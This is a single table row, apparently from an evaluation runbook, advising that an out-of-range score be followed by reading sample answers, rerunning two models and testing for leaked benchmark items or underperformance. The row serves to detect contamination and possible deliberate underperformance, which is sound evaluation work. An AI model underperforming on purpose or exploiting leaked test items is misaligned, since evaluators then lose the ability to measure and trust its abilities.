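| If the score falls outside | Read a sample of answers, rerun models 9 and 10, then test for leaked items or underperformance |
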